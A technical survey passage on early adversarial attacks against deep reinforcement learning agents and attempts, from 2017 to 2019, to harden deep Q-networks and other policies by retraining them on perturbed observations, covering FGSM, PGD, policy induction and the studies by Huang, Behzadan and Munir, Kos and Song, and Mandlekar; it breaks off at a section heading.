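# Early adversarial retraining of deep Q-networks on perturbed observations, 2017–2019

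## Deep Q-learning, gradient attacks and adversarial training

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network receives an observation, such as a video game frame, and outputs an action. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights based on the rewards that follow. One such network, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates how much future reward each available action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. These networks share a weakness with image classifiers. An attacker can make a well-trained agent choose a bad move by changing a frame's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

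Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tried to fix this vulnerability with adversarial retraining, a method from image classification. They took an agent that already performed well and continued training it while attacking its observations. Some used DQNs and others used different algorithms, but all borrowed their attacks from work on classifiers. The experiments therefore build on two older lines of research that had little connection before 2017.

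### Q-values and the DQN loss

DeepMind developed the DQN. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the same network design on seven Atari 2600 games and outperformed earlier methods on six. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the advance was learning joystick actions directly from raw pixels, without hand-crafted features.

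At each time step the game is in some state s. The agent picks an action a from a fixed list (between 4 and 18 joystick moves in those games), the game passes to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, which in Atari is the change in score. The return is the total reward from that step onwards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

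The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the highest expected return that any strategy can achieve after taking action a in state s. An agent that knew Q* exactly could play optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q-value at every step.

The agent sees only the screen, not the game's underlying state, and a single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave the network the last four frames together, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. An observation attack changes these numbers without changing the state of the game.

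Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, on average over what the next state may be:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over the next actions a′.

DQN training turns this condition into a loss. With θ for the weights of the network, the algorithm minimises

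L(θ) = E[ (y − Q(s, a; θ))² ], where y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻).

In the bootstrapped target y, only the reward r is observed. The rest is an estimate from an older copy of the network being trained, with weights θ⁻. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the older copy values the two possible next actions at 3.0 and 2.0. Then y = 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. If the current network puts Q(s, a) at 3.2, the squared error is 0.25, and the gradient step raises the estimate slightly towards 3.7. On the last step of a game there is no next state, so y is just r.

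In deep Q-learning, as Mnih and colleagues point out, the targets depend on the network's weights, whereas in supervised learning they are fixed before training begins. The training data also depend on the weights, because the agent's choices determine which situations it meets. If moving left has the highest estimated value, most new samples come from the left side of the screen, and if moving right then becomes the best action, most come from the right. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, while most methods for training neural networks assume independent samples.

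The replay memory addressed the problems with the training data. The algorithm stores every transition (s, a, r, s′) in a large buffer, which held one million frames in the 2013 experiments, and trains on small random batches from it. Random sampling breaks up the correlation between neighbouring frames. It also averages over many past versions of the agent's behaviour, so a sudden change in behaviour no longer changes the whole training set. Storing the transitions also lets the algorithm use each one more than once.

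The target network makes the targets change more slowly, though it doesn't make them correct. The 2013 pseudocode computed the target y from the same weights that the algorithm was updating. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an update that raises an estimate can then raise the target as well, and the process may diverge. The 2015 version of the DQN therefore computes y from a separate copy of the network, whose weights are updated every τ steps and held fixed in between. Between updates of the copy, the problem looks much like ordinary regression on given targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes this rule and introduces a variant, double DQN, which picks the best next action with the current network and takes its value from the target network, because the plain maximum tends to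 overestimate.

Some early hardening studies used actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses actions, a critic estimates future reward, and the algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, whose actor outputs a probability for each action. A3C replaces the replay memory with many copies of the agent playing in parallel. DDPG, introduced by Lillicrap and colleagues, keeps the replay memory and target networks but outputs real-valued actions, such as the torque on a joint. With such actions, a DQN would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the one with the highest estimated value.

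### FGSM and PGD

To train a classifier, one computes the gradient of a loss J(θ, x, c) with respect to the weights θ, where x is an image and c its correct label. An attacker can take the same loss, hold the weights fixed, and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. That gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel so as to make the classifier more wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this:

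x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, c))

The attack changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel.

For example, an image has three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.50, 0.05), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A classifier with two classes, A and B, computes a score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ and gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here z = 2.00 − 1.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, so A, the correct label, gets a probability of 0.65. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, 0.44, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−1.4, 1.1, −0.7). FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, (−, +, −). Adding ε = 0.1 times these signs to the pixels gives the attacked image, (0.40, 0.60, −0.05).

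No pixel can be darker than black, so the attacker clips the last value to 0. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes this step in its description of the method. The score of (0.40, 0.60, 0) is 1.60 − 1.80 + 0 = −0.20. The probability of A drops to 0.45, the loss rises to 0.80, and the classifier predicts B.

The three small changes work because each pushes the score the same way, and a real image has thousands of them. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that for a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. For the 28,224 inputs of an Atari DQN, a change of one grey level in 255 on every input would move a linear score as far as changing about 110 pixels of average weight from black to white. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue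 in the 2014 paper that common ones are, by design, close enough to linear for the shortcut to work. The evidence is FGSM's success against many of them.

Still, it is a shortcut. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM aims at speed and does not look for the best possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation on the search. It takes several steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

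xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵏ, c)) )

Π projects the image by moving any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. FGSM is the special case of a single step with α = ε. On the three-pixel classifier, two steps of 0.05 produce the same image as one step of 0.1, because the gradient of a linear score has the same direction everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes as the image changes, so a single step can overshoot or miss.

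In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested the strength of PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. They found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is empirical and comes from two image data sets, but it made PGD the natural test for claims of robustness.

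FGSM requires one gradient computation per step. According to *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey by Yuan, He and colleagues, a one-step attack may be the only feasible choice for heavy computations such as reinforcement learning. This partly explains why FGSM appears so often in the early work on DQNs.

### The attack on a DQN

FGSM needs a correct label and a loss that compares the network's output with that label. Pong frames have no labels for the correct joystick move, and a DQN outputs Q-values instead of the probabilities a classifier outputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) solved both problems with a method that later studies adopted or modified.

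For the label they take the network's own preferred action, a*, the one with the highest Q-value on the clean frame. The assumption is that a trained agent usually plays well, so that pushing it off its choice will usually hurt. For the probabilities they pass the Q-values through a softmax with temperature 1:

p(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b.

The loss is then J = −log p(a*), just as for a classifier with correct class a*, and FGSM and PGD work as before.

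The softmax step looks cosmetic, but the attack fails without it. A DQN simply takes the top action, which amounts to a probability of 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters which action is on top, so the gradient is zero for nearly every input and gives the attacker no direction. The softmax supplies a smooth quantity that responds to small changes. It exists only inside the attacker's calculation, and the agent goes on taking the top action. (A3C needs no such detour, since its actor outputs probabilities already.)

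Writing out the gradient shows what the attack does to the Q-values:

∇ₓ J = Σ p(a) ∇ₓ Q(s, a) − ∇ₓ Q(s, a*)

A step in this direction lowers the preferred action's value relative to a weighted average over all actions. Among the alternatives, those with the highest Q-values carry the most weight. With only two actions, the softmax depends only on the gap between their Q-values, so the three-pixel example applies unchanged. Let A stand for "left", B for "right", and z for Q(left) − Q(right). On the clean observation, z is 0.6 and the agent prefers left. After the FGSM step, z is −0.2 and the agent moves right, although the ball has not moved.

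This attack can backfire if the agent's preferred move was a mistake, because it may push the agent towards a better one. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) also object, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. They note that an agent can have a worst action, whereas an image classifier has no worst label. The attack may therefore understate what an attacker could do to such an agent.

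### Adversarial training of classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images produced by their own attack, FGSM. Their loss gives equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version, which is recomputed against the current weights throughout training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit evidently comes from the direction of the perturbation. The adversarially trained network was still highly confident when it made mistakes, at 81.4% on average.

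Mądry and colleagues put the whole idea into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, c) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε in size.

The inner maximization is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimization is the training, a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, one draws a batch of images, attacks each with a few steps of PGD, updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels, and repeats with the next batch.

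Even in image classification, the field adversarial training was developed for, the best networks trained this way kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks tested. Withstanding strong attacks also took a considerably larger network, and so more computation, than classifying clean images.

Under this formula, a small worst-case loss means that no perturbation up to ε can fool the classifier on the data in question. This guarantee holds only if the inner search found something close to the worst case, and it does not cover perturbations larger than ε.

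Adversarial training for classifiers also assumes that a perturbed input keeps its original label, c. A handwritten 7 with slightly altered pixels is still a 7, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe their procedure as copying the label from a nearby point. This assumption is almost trivially true for small enough ε. The DQN loss has no such label, only a target that the network helps to produce, which is one reason the classifier method fits Q-learning badly.

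### What the attacker knows, and when the attack comes

A white-box attacker knows the network, including its weights, and can compute the gradients above directly. A black-box attacker cannot compute them directly. Yuan and colleagues define such an attacker as having the same access as an ordinary user, who supplies inputs and sees outputs.

Attackers who lack access to a network's gradients usually attack a substitute. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, describe how an attacker can query the target, train a replica on its outputs, and run FGSM on the replica to generate perturbations to use against the target. This often works because perturbations made for one network tend to transfer to others trained for the same task.

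Huang and colleagues use "black-box" in a somewhat different sense. Their attacker has access to the game simulator and trains its own agent. In one setting the attacker knows the target's algorithm and architecture but not its random initialisation, and in the other it does not know the algorithm either. A score under a "black-box attack" therefore means little without knowing which of these settings produced it.

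The effect of an attack also depends on its timing. At test time the weights are fixed, so the attacker can only degrade the trained agent's performance. During training, the network learns from the altered observations, so the attack can change the policy itself. Behzadan and Munir study both cases. Their attacker intercepts frames between the game and the agent and may alter any pixel within the perturbation bound, but cannot change the score, the reward function or the learning algorithm. To run FGSM during training, the attacker needs the Q-network's current weights.

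Adversarial retraining uses this second kind of attack as a defense. The designer perturbs the training observations in the hope that the agent will score better when an attacker perturbs its observations at test time.

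## Early 2017: the first attacks through game frames and the first retraining test

At the start of 2017, it was not obvious that game-playing agents needed such a defense. Huang and colleagues note that an agent collects its own training data, so the learning algorithm and the random starting weights both affect which situations it meets. Two agents trained on the same game might therefore process the screen quite differently. Some algorithms might produce agents that resist attack, and an attacker who couldn't see an agent's weights might gain little by developing attacks on a substitute agent.

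Four papers tested these possibilities between January and May 2017, all on Atari games or a home-made version of Pong. The last also tried retraining as a remedy.

### Attacks on agents that had finished training

Huang and colleagues trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). TRPO plays a batch of games with the current policy, then updates the policy while limiting how far the action probabilities may move. All the agents had the same network design, so differences in vulnerability between algorithms could not come from the architecture. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. They averaged each result over ten games. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, left only one agent to test.

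The attacker perturbed every frame with FGSM. Huang and colleagues varied how the attacker could spread the change over the d inputs. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation, the three versions are:

- ℓ∞ norm: η = ε · sign(g). Every input changes by ε, as in the standard method.
- ℓ2 norm: η = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient vector. The perturbation is as long as the ℓ∞ one, but inputs with a steeper gradient change more.
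- ℓ1 norm: the attacker takes the inputs in order of gradient size and changes each as far as possible, until the changes add up to εd.

These agents have 28,224 inputs, so ε = 0.001 gives an ℓ1 budget of 28.2. This is enough to turn 28 inputs from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

In many cases, the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut an agent's score by 50% or more, which is strong evidence that these networks are sensitive to tiny changes in their input. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the attacked frame in that format would restore the original. The attacker would therefore have to write directly into the rescaled pixel values that enter the network.

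For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage. In one Pong example, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN missed the real ball and lost the point. A person could see this change, so perturbations with the same ε can differ in how visible they are.

DQN agents were more susceptible than A3C and TRPO agents, especially to the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues do not explain why. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on a DQN uses a softmax over Q-values, while the attacks on A3C and TRPO use the policy's own probabilities. The amount of training may also have differed. The TRPO and A3C agents each had 200 million steps, but for DQN the paper gives only a training time of two days.

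A month later, in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) compared DQN and A3C on five games, three of which Huang and colleagues had also used. They too found DQN agents more vulnerable in most games, but the exception was Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues saw the difference most clearly. They also used a different attack, a slower, optimisation-based method that searches for a minimal perturbation and pushes the agent towards its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally outscores DQN on Atari. Because the two studies used different attacks and separately trained agents, they can't show whether that explanation is right or which algorithm is more vulnerable in Pong.

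Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one agent and used them against another, trying every pairing of their best agents. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less about the target. Perturbations from an agent with the same algorithm but different starting weights did less damage than white-box ones, and those from an agent with a different algorithm did even less. Even these lowered scores significantly in most games, particularly at larger ε. With the ℓ1 norm, changing the algorithm made hardly any difference in most cases. The fake ball suggests a reason, since any agent that plays Pong well has to track the ball, however it learned to play.

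So neither the choice of algorithm nor the agent's private experience gave much protection. Huang and colleagues suggested two defenses, training on perturbed examples and detecting them at test time, but left both to future work.

### An attack on the learning process

A month before that paper, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, had attacked a DQN while it was still learning. They call this policy induction because the attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular bad policy.

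The attacker can alter frames but not the score. They know the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the agent updates its target network, but not the agent's weights or exact architecture. They must alter each new frame before the agent sees it.

Before the agent starts training, the attacker trains a DQN of their own with the reward reversed, which yields a policy that plays to lose. They also set up a replica of the agent's networks with random weights. Then, for every transition (s, a, r, s′), the attack runs as follows:

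1. The attacker looks up the action that the losing policy would choose in s′.
2. Using the replica, they compute a perturbation δ that gives this action the highest Q-value.
3. They train the replica on the transition with s′ + δ in place of s′, so that it keeps pace with the agent.
4. They show s′ + δ to the agent.

If the perturbation carries over from the replica, it harms the agent in two ways. The agent is likely to pick the losing move at once, because that move now looks best. The altered frame also goes into the replay memory, where it corrupts later training. When the agent draws this transition, its bootstrapped target is

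y = r + γ max Q(s′ + δ, a′; θ⁻).

The reward r is still correct, but the estimate of future reward comes from a frame the attacker has altered, so the perturbation affects the training target.

Behzadan and Munir tested the attack on a version of Pong written in Python, with 80 by 80 pixel greyscale frames, three actions and a simple computer opponent. Without an attack, their DQN needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time. After two weeks, it won more than 80% of the time.

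They first checked how easily an attacker could change the DQN's choice of action. At regular intervals during ordinary training, they drew 100 random observations from the replay memory and attacked them with FGSM and with the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which alters the few pixels with the most influence on the output. JSMA succeeded every time throughout training, while FGSM's success rate fell by about one per cent for every 100,000 observations the agent had seen. This was an early hint that a network can become more resistant to one attack without becoming more resistant to another.

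They then tried the same perturbations on a second Q-network with a similar architecture, trained on the same replay memory, and more than 70% still worked. This was an easier test for the attacker than Huang and colleagues', in which every agent had gathered its own data.

In the main experiment, the attacker used JSMA on the replica throughout the target's training. The attacked agent's reward quickly fell below that of an undisturbed agent and stayed there, and the agent kept losing. Behzadan and Munir's survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) describes the outcome more strongly, saying that the agent learned a policy that always lost, in almost the same number of steps as normal training takes to reach its best performance.

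The evidence for this is a single plot of reward over time, recorded entirely under attack. The agent could have been losing because it had learned a bad policy, because the frames it was seeing were misleading, or both. Testing the attacked agent on clean frames would have separated these explanations, but Behzadan and Munir report no such test. They did show that a DQN can fail to learn the game when an attacker controls its observations during training.

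Adversarial retraining deliberately exposes an agent to perturbed observations, and in early 2017 Behzadan and Munir were doubtful about it. They argued that it only increases the size of perturbation an attacker needs, that finding all possible adversarial examples is computationally infeasible, and that the retrained network will have new ones. They suggested instead that an agent could take more random actions whenever its performance drops, which would reduce the attacker's control over its behavior. By December, however, they were training DQNs with some of the frames perturbed.

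### Kos and Song's Pong agent

Kos and Song reported the first retraining test in May 2017, in a short workshop paper, *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*. Two months earlier, Lin and colleagues had written that they knew of no earlier work on defending deep reinforcement learning agents.

Kos and Song used A3C rather than a DQN to play Pong, with each frame cropped and shrunk to 42 by 42 grey pixels. A3C has no replay memory and takes no maximum over Q-values, so its bootstrapped targets can't be corrupted in the same way as in the policy induction attack. Success with this agent is therefore weak evidence of whether retraining would work for a DQN.

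Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) groups Kos and Song with work that attacked DQN agents and put the adversarial frames into a replay buffer, but Kos and Song did neither.

Kos and Song first trained the agent on clean frames until it had achieved the optimal reward for several episodes. They then compared two ways of perturbing every frame, FGSM and random noise. They drew the noise for each pixel from a uniform distribution between 0 and a chosen level.

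Noise levels up to 0.02 did little harm, and levels of 0.05 or more severely lowered the agent's score. FGSM was already effective at ε = 0.001, so noise had to be at least 20 times as large to do serious damage. The noise could only brighten pixels, by half the noise level on average, while FGSM brightens some and darkens others. Some of the harm from noise may therefore have come from brightening the whole screen, and noise centred on zero might have been even weaker.

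### Choosing the moment

Attacking an agent, unlike attacking a classifier, also involves choosing when to attack. Kos and Song tried three schedules with ε = 0.001.

In the first, they perturbed every tenth frame and left the others clean. This did not work very well, perhaps because the agent had nine clean frames in which to correct each mistake. In the second, they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and added the same one to the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. A perturbation evidently stays effective while the picture changes a little, so an attacker can save nine tenths of the computation.

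In the third schedule, Kos and Song attacked only when the agent's critic valued the clean frame above 1.4, which tends to happen when the agent is close to scoring. The critic-guided attack was much more effective than the fixed schedule of one frame in ten, although it injected about 120 perturbations per episode against the fixed schedule's 125.

Lin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They measured how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst:

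c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s. For a DQN they used the softmax of the Q-values. Their attacker struck only when c(s) exceeded a threshold. Averaged over five games, attacking 25% of the time steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

The critic's value and the gap between the best and worst actions can indicate different moments to attack. After the agent has hit a winning shot in Pong, the critic's value may be high although no paddle movement can change the result. The gap should be small then, so an attacker using it would wait. Neither paper compares the two signals directly, but both show that a defense tested only against evenly spread perturbations has not been tested against the attacker who needs the fewest.

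### Retraining on perturbed frames

For the retraining test, Kos and Song took the agent that played well on clean frames and continued training it with every frame perturbed (an attack probability of 1 in this report's terms). They retrained some agents on random noise at a level of 0.05 or 0.1, and others on FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.001 or 0.005. Once an agent performed well again, they froze its weights and measured its score under FGSM with ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

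Unlike a classifier in adversarial training, the Pong agent has no correct labels, so it must learn from points later won and lost which actions work best when frames are perturbed. The procedure does not explicitly train the network to respond to a perturbed frame as it would to the clean one.

The retrained agents became more resistant to FGSM, provided the noise or perturbation during retraining was strong enough. It is surprising that random noise helped, because Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training classifiers on noise gave almost no protection. Kos and Song thought that FGSM retraining might work better than noise retraining, but they called all of these results preliminary.

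They found it more interesting that resistance carried over to other perturbation sizes. An agent retrained with FGSM at one size also withstood FGSM perturbations "of much greater (or smaller) magnitude". The largest increase they tested was tenfold, from retraining at 0.001 to testing at 0.01. The agent retrained at 0.005 was tested at no more than twice that size.

If this holds, it is more than one would expect from adversarial training even for classifiers. But all of the tests used FGSM. A larger ε moves the frame further along a direction computed in the same way, so it doesn't test whether the agent is weak in other directions.

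### The map of chosen actions

Kos and Song's own appendix gives a reason for caution. To see how the policy behaves around one frame x, they drew a map with two axes. One axis, d₁, points in the direction of the FGSM perturbation, and the other, d₂, in a random direction at right angles to it. For each point on the map they fed the network the image

x + u d₁ + v d₂,

where u and v are the distances along the two axes. Because A3C picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, they sampled the action seven times and coloured the point by the most frequent one.

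A network that reliably withstood small perturbations would show one large patch of a single colour around the original frame. The baseline agent's map had many small patches instead, so a slight change to the image could change the agent's action. The maps of the agents retrained on noise (at 0.1) and on FGSM (at ε = 0.005) looked even more fragmented.

Some of the six joystick actions in Pong do the same thing, which could have made the maps look more fragmented than they were. Kos and Song checked for this by merging the actions into three (move up, move down and do nothing), but the maps remained fragmented.

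The sampling method could still account for part of the effect. If the network gave "up" a probability of 55% and "down" 45% at every point on the map, its output would be perfectly smooth. But with seven samples per point, "down" would be the more frequent action at about 39% of the points, and the map would look like random speckle. This is a realistic possibility in Pong, because an agent has little reason to prefer any action while the ball is far away. The maps also cover only a single frame. Plotting the action probabilities themselves over many frames would have been more convincing.

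If the fragmentation is real, the agent could still score well under FGSM, because FGSM's single step may land on a harmless perturbation right beside a harmful one. A multi-step attack such as PGD would have a better chance of finding the harmful one. Retraining might then have made FGSM worse at finding the agent's weaknesses without removing many of them. Kos and Song did not run the test that would distinguish this from a real gain in robustness.

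They acknowledge that a retrained agent may still be vulnerable to other methods, such as optimisation-based attacks. They add that these attacks are much slower, often too slow to use against an agent that has to act in real time.

Their timing experiment weakens this reassurance, at least for Pong. If one perturbation still works over ten frames, the attacker has ten frames' time to compute the next. Speed also doesn't matter to a researcher testing a defense in a simulator, who can pause the game while computing the attack. Lin and colleagues had used an optimisation-based attack on Pong agents two months earlier. Later groups tested retrained agents against stronger attacks, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that naive adversarial training did not reliably help.

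### What the Pong test left unmeasured

Kos and Song tested one algorithm on one game, Pong, which Zhang and colleagues describe as one of the simplest Atari environments. Kos and Song plot their results as curves but give no table of scores and don't say how many agents each curve represents, so readers can't tell how much the outcome depended on a lucky or unlucky training run.

The paper also does not report the retrained agents' scores on unperturbed games. A defense may not be worth using if the agent can no longer play those games well. The maps contain one small sign that retraining changed ordinary play. On the unaltered frame, the baseline agent most often moved down, while the agent retrained on FGSM did nothing. One frame is too little evidence to tell whether this change helped, hurt or made no difference.

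The retraining test also lacked a control agent that continued training for equally long on clean frames, so it is hard to say how much of the added resistance came from the perturbations and how much from the extra training. In Behzadan and Munir's January figures, FGSM slowly became less effective against their DQN during ordinary training, so extra training alone could have added some resistance.

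Kos and Song do not specify whether the FGSM perturbations used in retraining were computed from the agent's current weights or from a fixed earlier copy. With a fixed copy, the agent could learn to handle that copy's perturbations without being trained against new weaknesses that developed as its own weights changed.

In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir report the resistance to larger and smaller FGSM perturbations but omit two qualifications, the fragmented maps and the warning about other attacks. They also class Kos and Song's experiments as training-time attacks, although the attacked agent had finished its training.

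## 2017–2018: retraining in simulated control tasks

Later in 2017, two groups trained agents under attack in simulated control tasks instead of Atari games. The agents balanced poles, drove a car up a hill and made jointed figures run. Each observation was a short list of physical quantities, such as joint angles and velocities, rather than thousands of pixels.

Both groups also hoped that training under attack would help an agent cope with differences between simulated and real robots, a benefit Kos and Song had not looked for. Engineers often train a robot's policy in a simulator because trial and error on real hardware is expensive, but the real robot never quite matches the simulated one. It may be heavier, or its feet may slip more. Coping with such differences is not the same as resisting observation attacks, and neither paper gives a score for a hardened agent whose observations are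 under attack.

### Making the agent act harder

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, describe a machine and its sensors with two equations:

s′ = f(s, a; μ) + ν

o = g(s) + ω

When the machine is in state s, the agent sees only an observation o. It takes action a, and the machine moves to state s′. An attacker can interfere in three places. Changing μ alters physical properties such as mass or friction, which Mandlekar and colleagues call dynamics noise. Changing ν moves the machine itself, as a shove would (process noise). The only observation attack is changing ω, which falsifies the sensor reading without moving the machine (observation noise).

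They compute all three kinds of perturbation from the size of the agent's action. Their policy network outputs a mean action m(s), and the agent draws its actual action at random from around that mean. The perturbation is

δ = k · ∇ₛ ‖m(s)‖²,

where k sets the strength. It moves the state in the direction that makes the agent act more forcefully, on the reasoning that large actions can destabilise the machine.

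For example, suppose a pole leans by 0.10 radians and is falling at 0.20 radians per second. The policy pushes with a force of 3 × angle + 1 × speed, which is 0.50. The gradient of the squared force is 2 × 0.50 × (3, 1) = (3, 1). Adding k = 0.01 times this gradient changes the observed angle to 0.13 and the observed speed to 0.21, which raises the force to 0.60.

Mandlekar and colleagues avoided FGSM because it would have changed the angle and the speed by the same amount. These quantities have different scales, so one step size can't suit both. Zhang and colleagues and Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, nevertheless describe the method as FGSM. The difference matters when comparing results because k is a multiplier, not a perturbation bound, so the perturbation grows with the gradient and vanishes when the policy's mean action is zero.

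For dynamics noise, the attacker needs the gradient with respect to the physical parameters μ, so the network must take them as extra inputs. Mandlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their values are not usually available in the real world.

They trained the agents with TRPO and perturbed each time step with a set probability. The probability started at zero, where the algorithm perturbs only the first step of each episode. It rose every 200 iterations, to a maximum of 0.1 for process noise and 0.5 for dynamics noise, over 2,000 iterations in total. They found this gradual increase necessary for the policies to converge. The nearly clean early phase served a similar purpose to Kos and Song's use of an already trained agent as the starting point.

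### Adversarial against random perturbations

The experiments used four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Inverted Pendulum, Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker. Mandlekar and colleagues compared agents trained without perturbations, with random perturbations and with adversarial ones.

On Inverted Pendulum, all three kinds of agent performed optimally without perturbations. Process noise badly affected the agent trained without perturbations. Under adversarial process noise, the adversarially trained agent did best at the perturbation frequencies used in its training, but the randomly trained agent did better at higher frequencies. Under random process noise, the adversarially trained agent continued to perform well at every frequency, while the randomly trained agent got worse as the frequency rose. Each curve shows a single selected agent, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

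Choosing dynamics noise by gradient rather than at random made little difference. On Walker, agents trained either way performed as well at every perturbation frequency as they did without perturbations. Mandlekar and colleagues also tested agents on a grid of masses and frictions, with 100 episodes for each combination. The adversarially trained agents tended to get higher rewards than the randomly trained ones, but both were much more robust than agents trained without perturbations. The researchers concluded that it was unclear whether adversarial training on dynamics noise brought a substantial benefit.

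This is partly because both agents train on widely varying physics. In the random version, the algorithm randomly draws the physical parameters from between half and one and a half times their normal values. The adversarial version makes the same random draw and then adds a gradient step.

In the comparison for process noise, the random perturbation of each coordinate lies between −δ and δ, where δ is the adversarial perturbation of that coordinate. The random perturbation is therefore half as large on average, and its range still depends on the gradient. Noise of the same size as the attack, drawn without the gradient, would have been a cleaner control.

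Mandlekar and colleagues also proposed an explanation from control theory. If a machine needs nearly all its available force just to stay stable, a small change can tip it over, so a robust policy should use less force. The theorem behind this covers linear systems, and they used it only as a guide for their nonlinear tasks. They measured the mean squared action of the agents trained on dynamics noise, with nothing disturbing them:

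| Perturbations in training | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Walker | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.152 | 5.613 | 15.162 | 1.413 |
| Random | 2.637 | 4.492 | 9.247 | 0.028 |
| Adversarial | 4.608 | 5.903 | 8.749 | 0.015 |

The explanation fits the results on Inverted Pendulum and Walker, but on Hopper the adversarially trained agent used more than twice as much effort as the ordinary one. Even on Inverted Pendulum, random perturbations produced nearly all of the reduction in effort.

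Mandlekar and colleagues list improved resistance to changed observations among their contributions, but they left out their results on observation noise for lack of space. Their published results therefore concern agents that see the machine's true state.

### Objections to the method

Pattanaik and colleagues, whose paper followed in December 2017, raised three objections. One is that the objective is a heuristic, because the perturbation that produces the largest action need not do the most harm. This is fair. If process noise really has tilted the pole further, a harder push may be exactly what it needs. The squared action does not depend on the reward at all, and Mandlekar and colleagues themselves planned to try perturbations based on an estimate of the reward gradient. (Pattanaik and colleagues do get one detail backwards, describing the attacker as minimising the size of the action.)

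Mandlekar and colleagues have been criticized for the high variance of their results and for reporting their best agents instead of averages. Both points are accurate, and they disclose both. They trained 15 agents of each type and kept the one with the best learning curve, because their method also tended to produce poor agents.

The ordinary agents were selected in the same way, so the comparison does not obviously favour adversarial training. But selecting the best agents hides how often adversarial training fails. This may not bother an engineer who can train 15 agents in a simulator and deploy the best one, but it matters more when asking whether training under attack makes a typical agent more robust.

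### Aiming at the worst action

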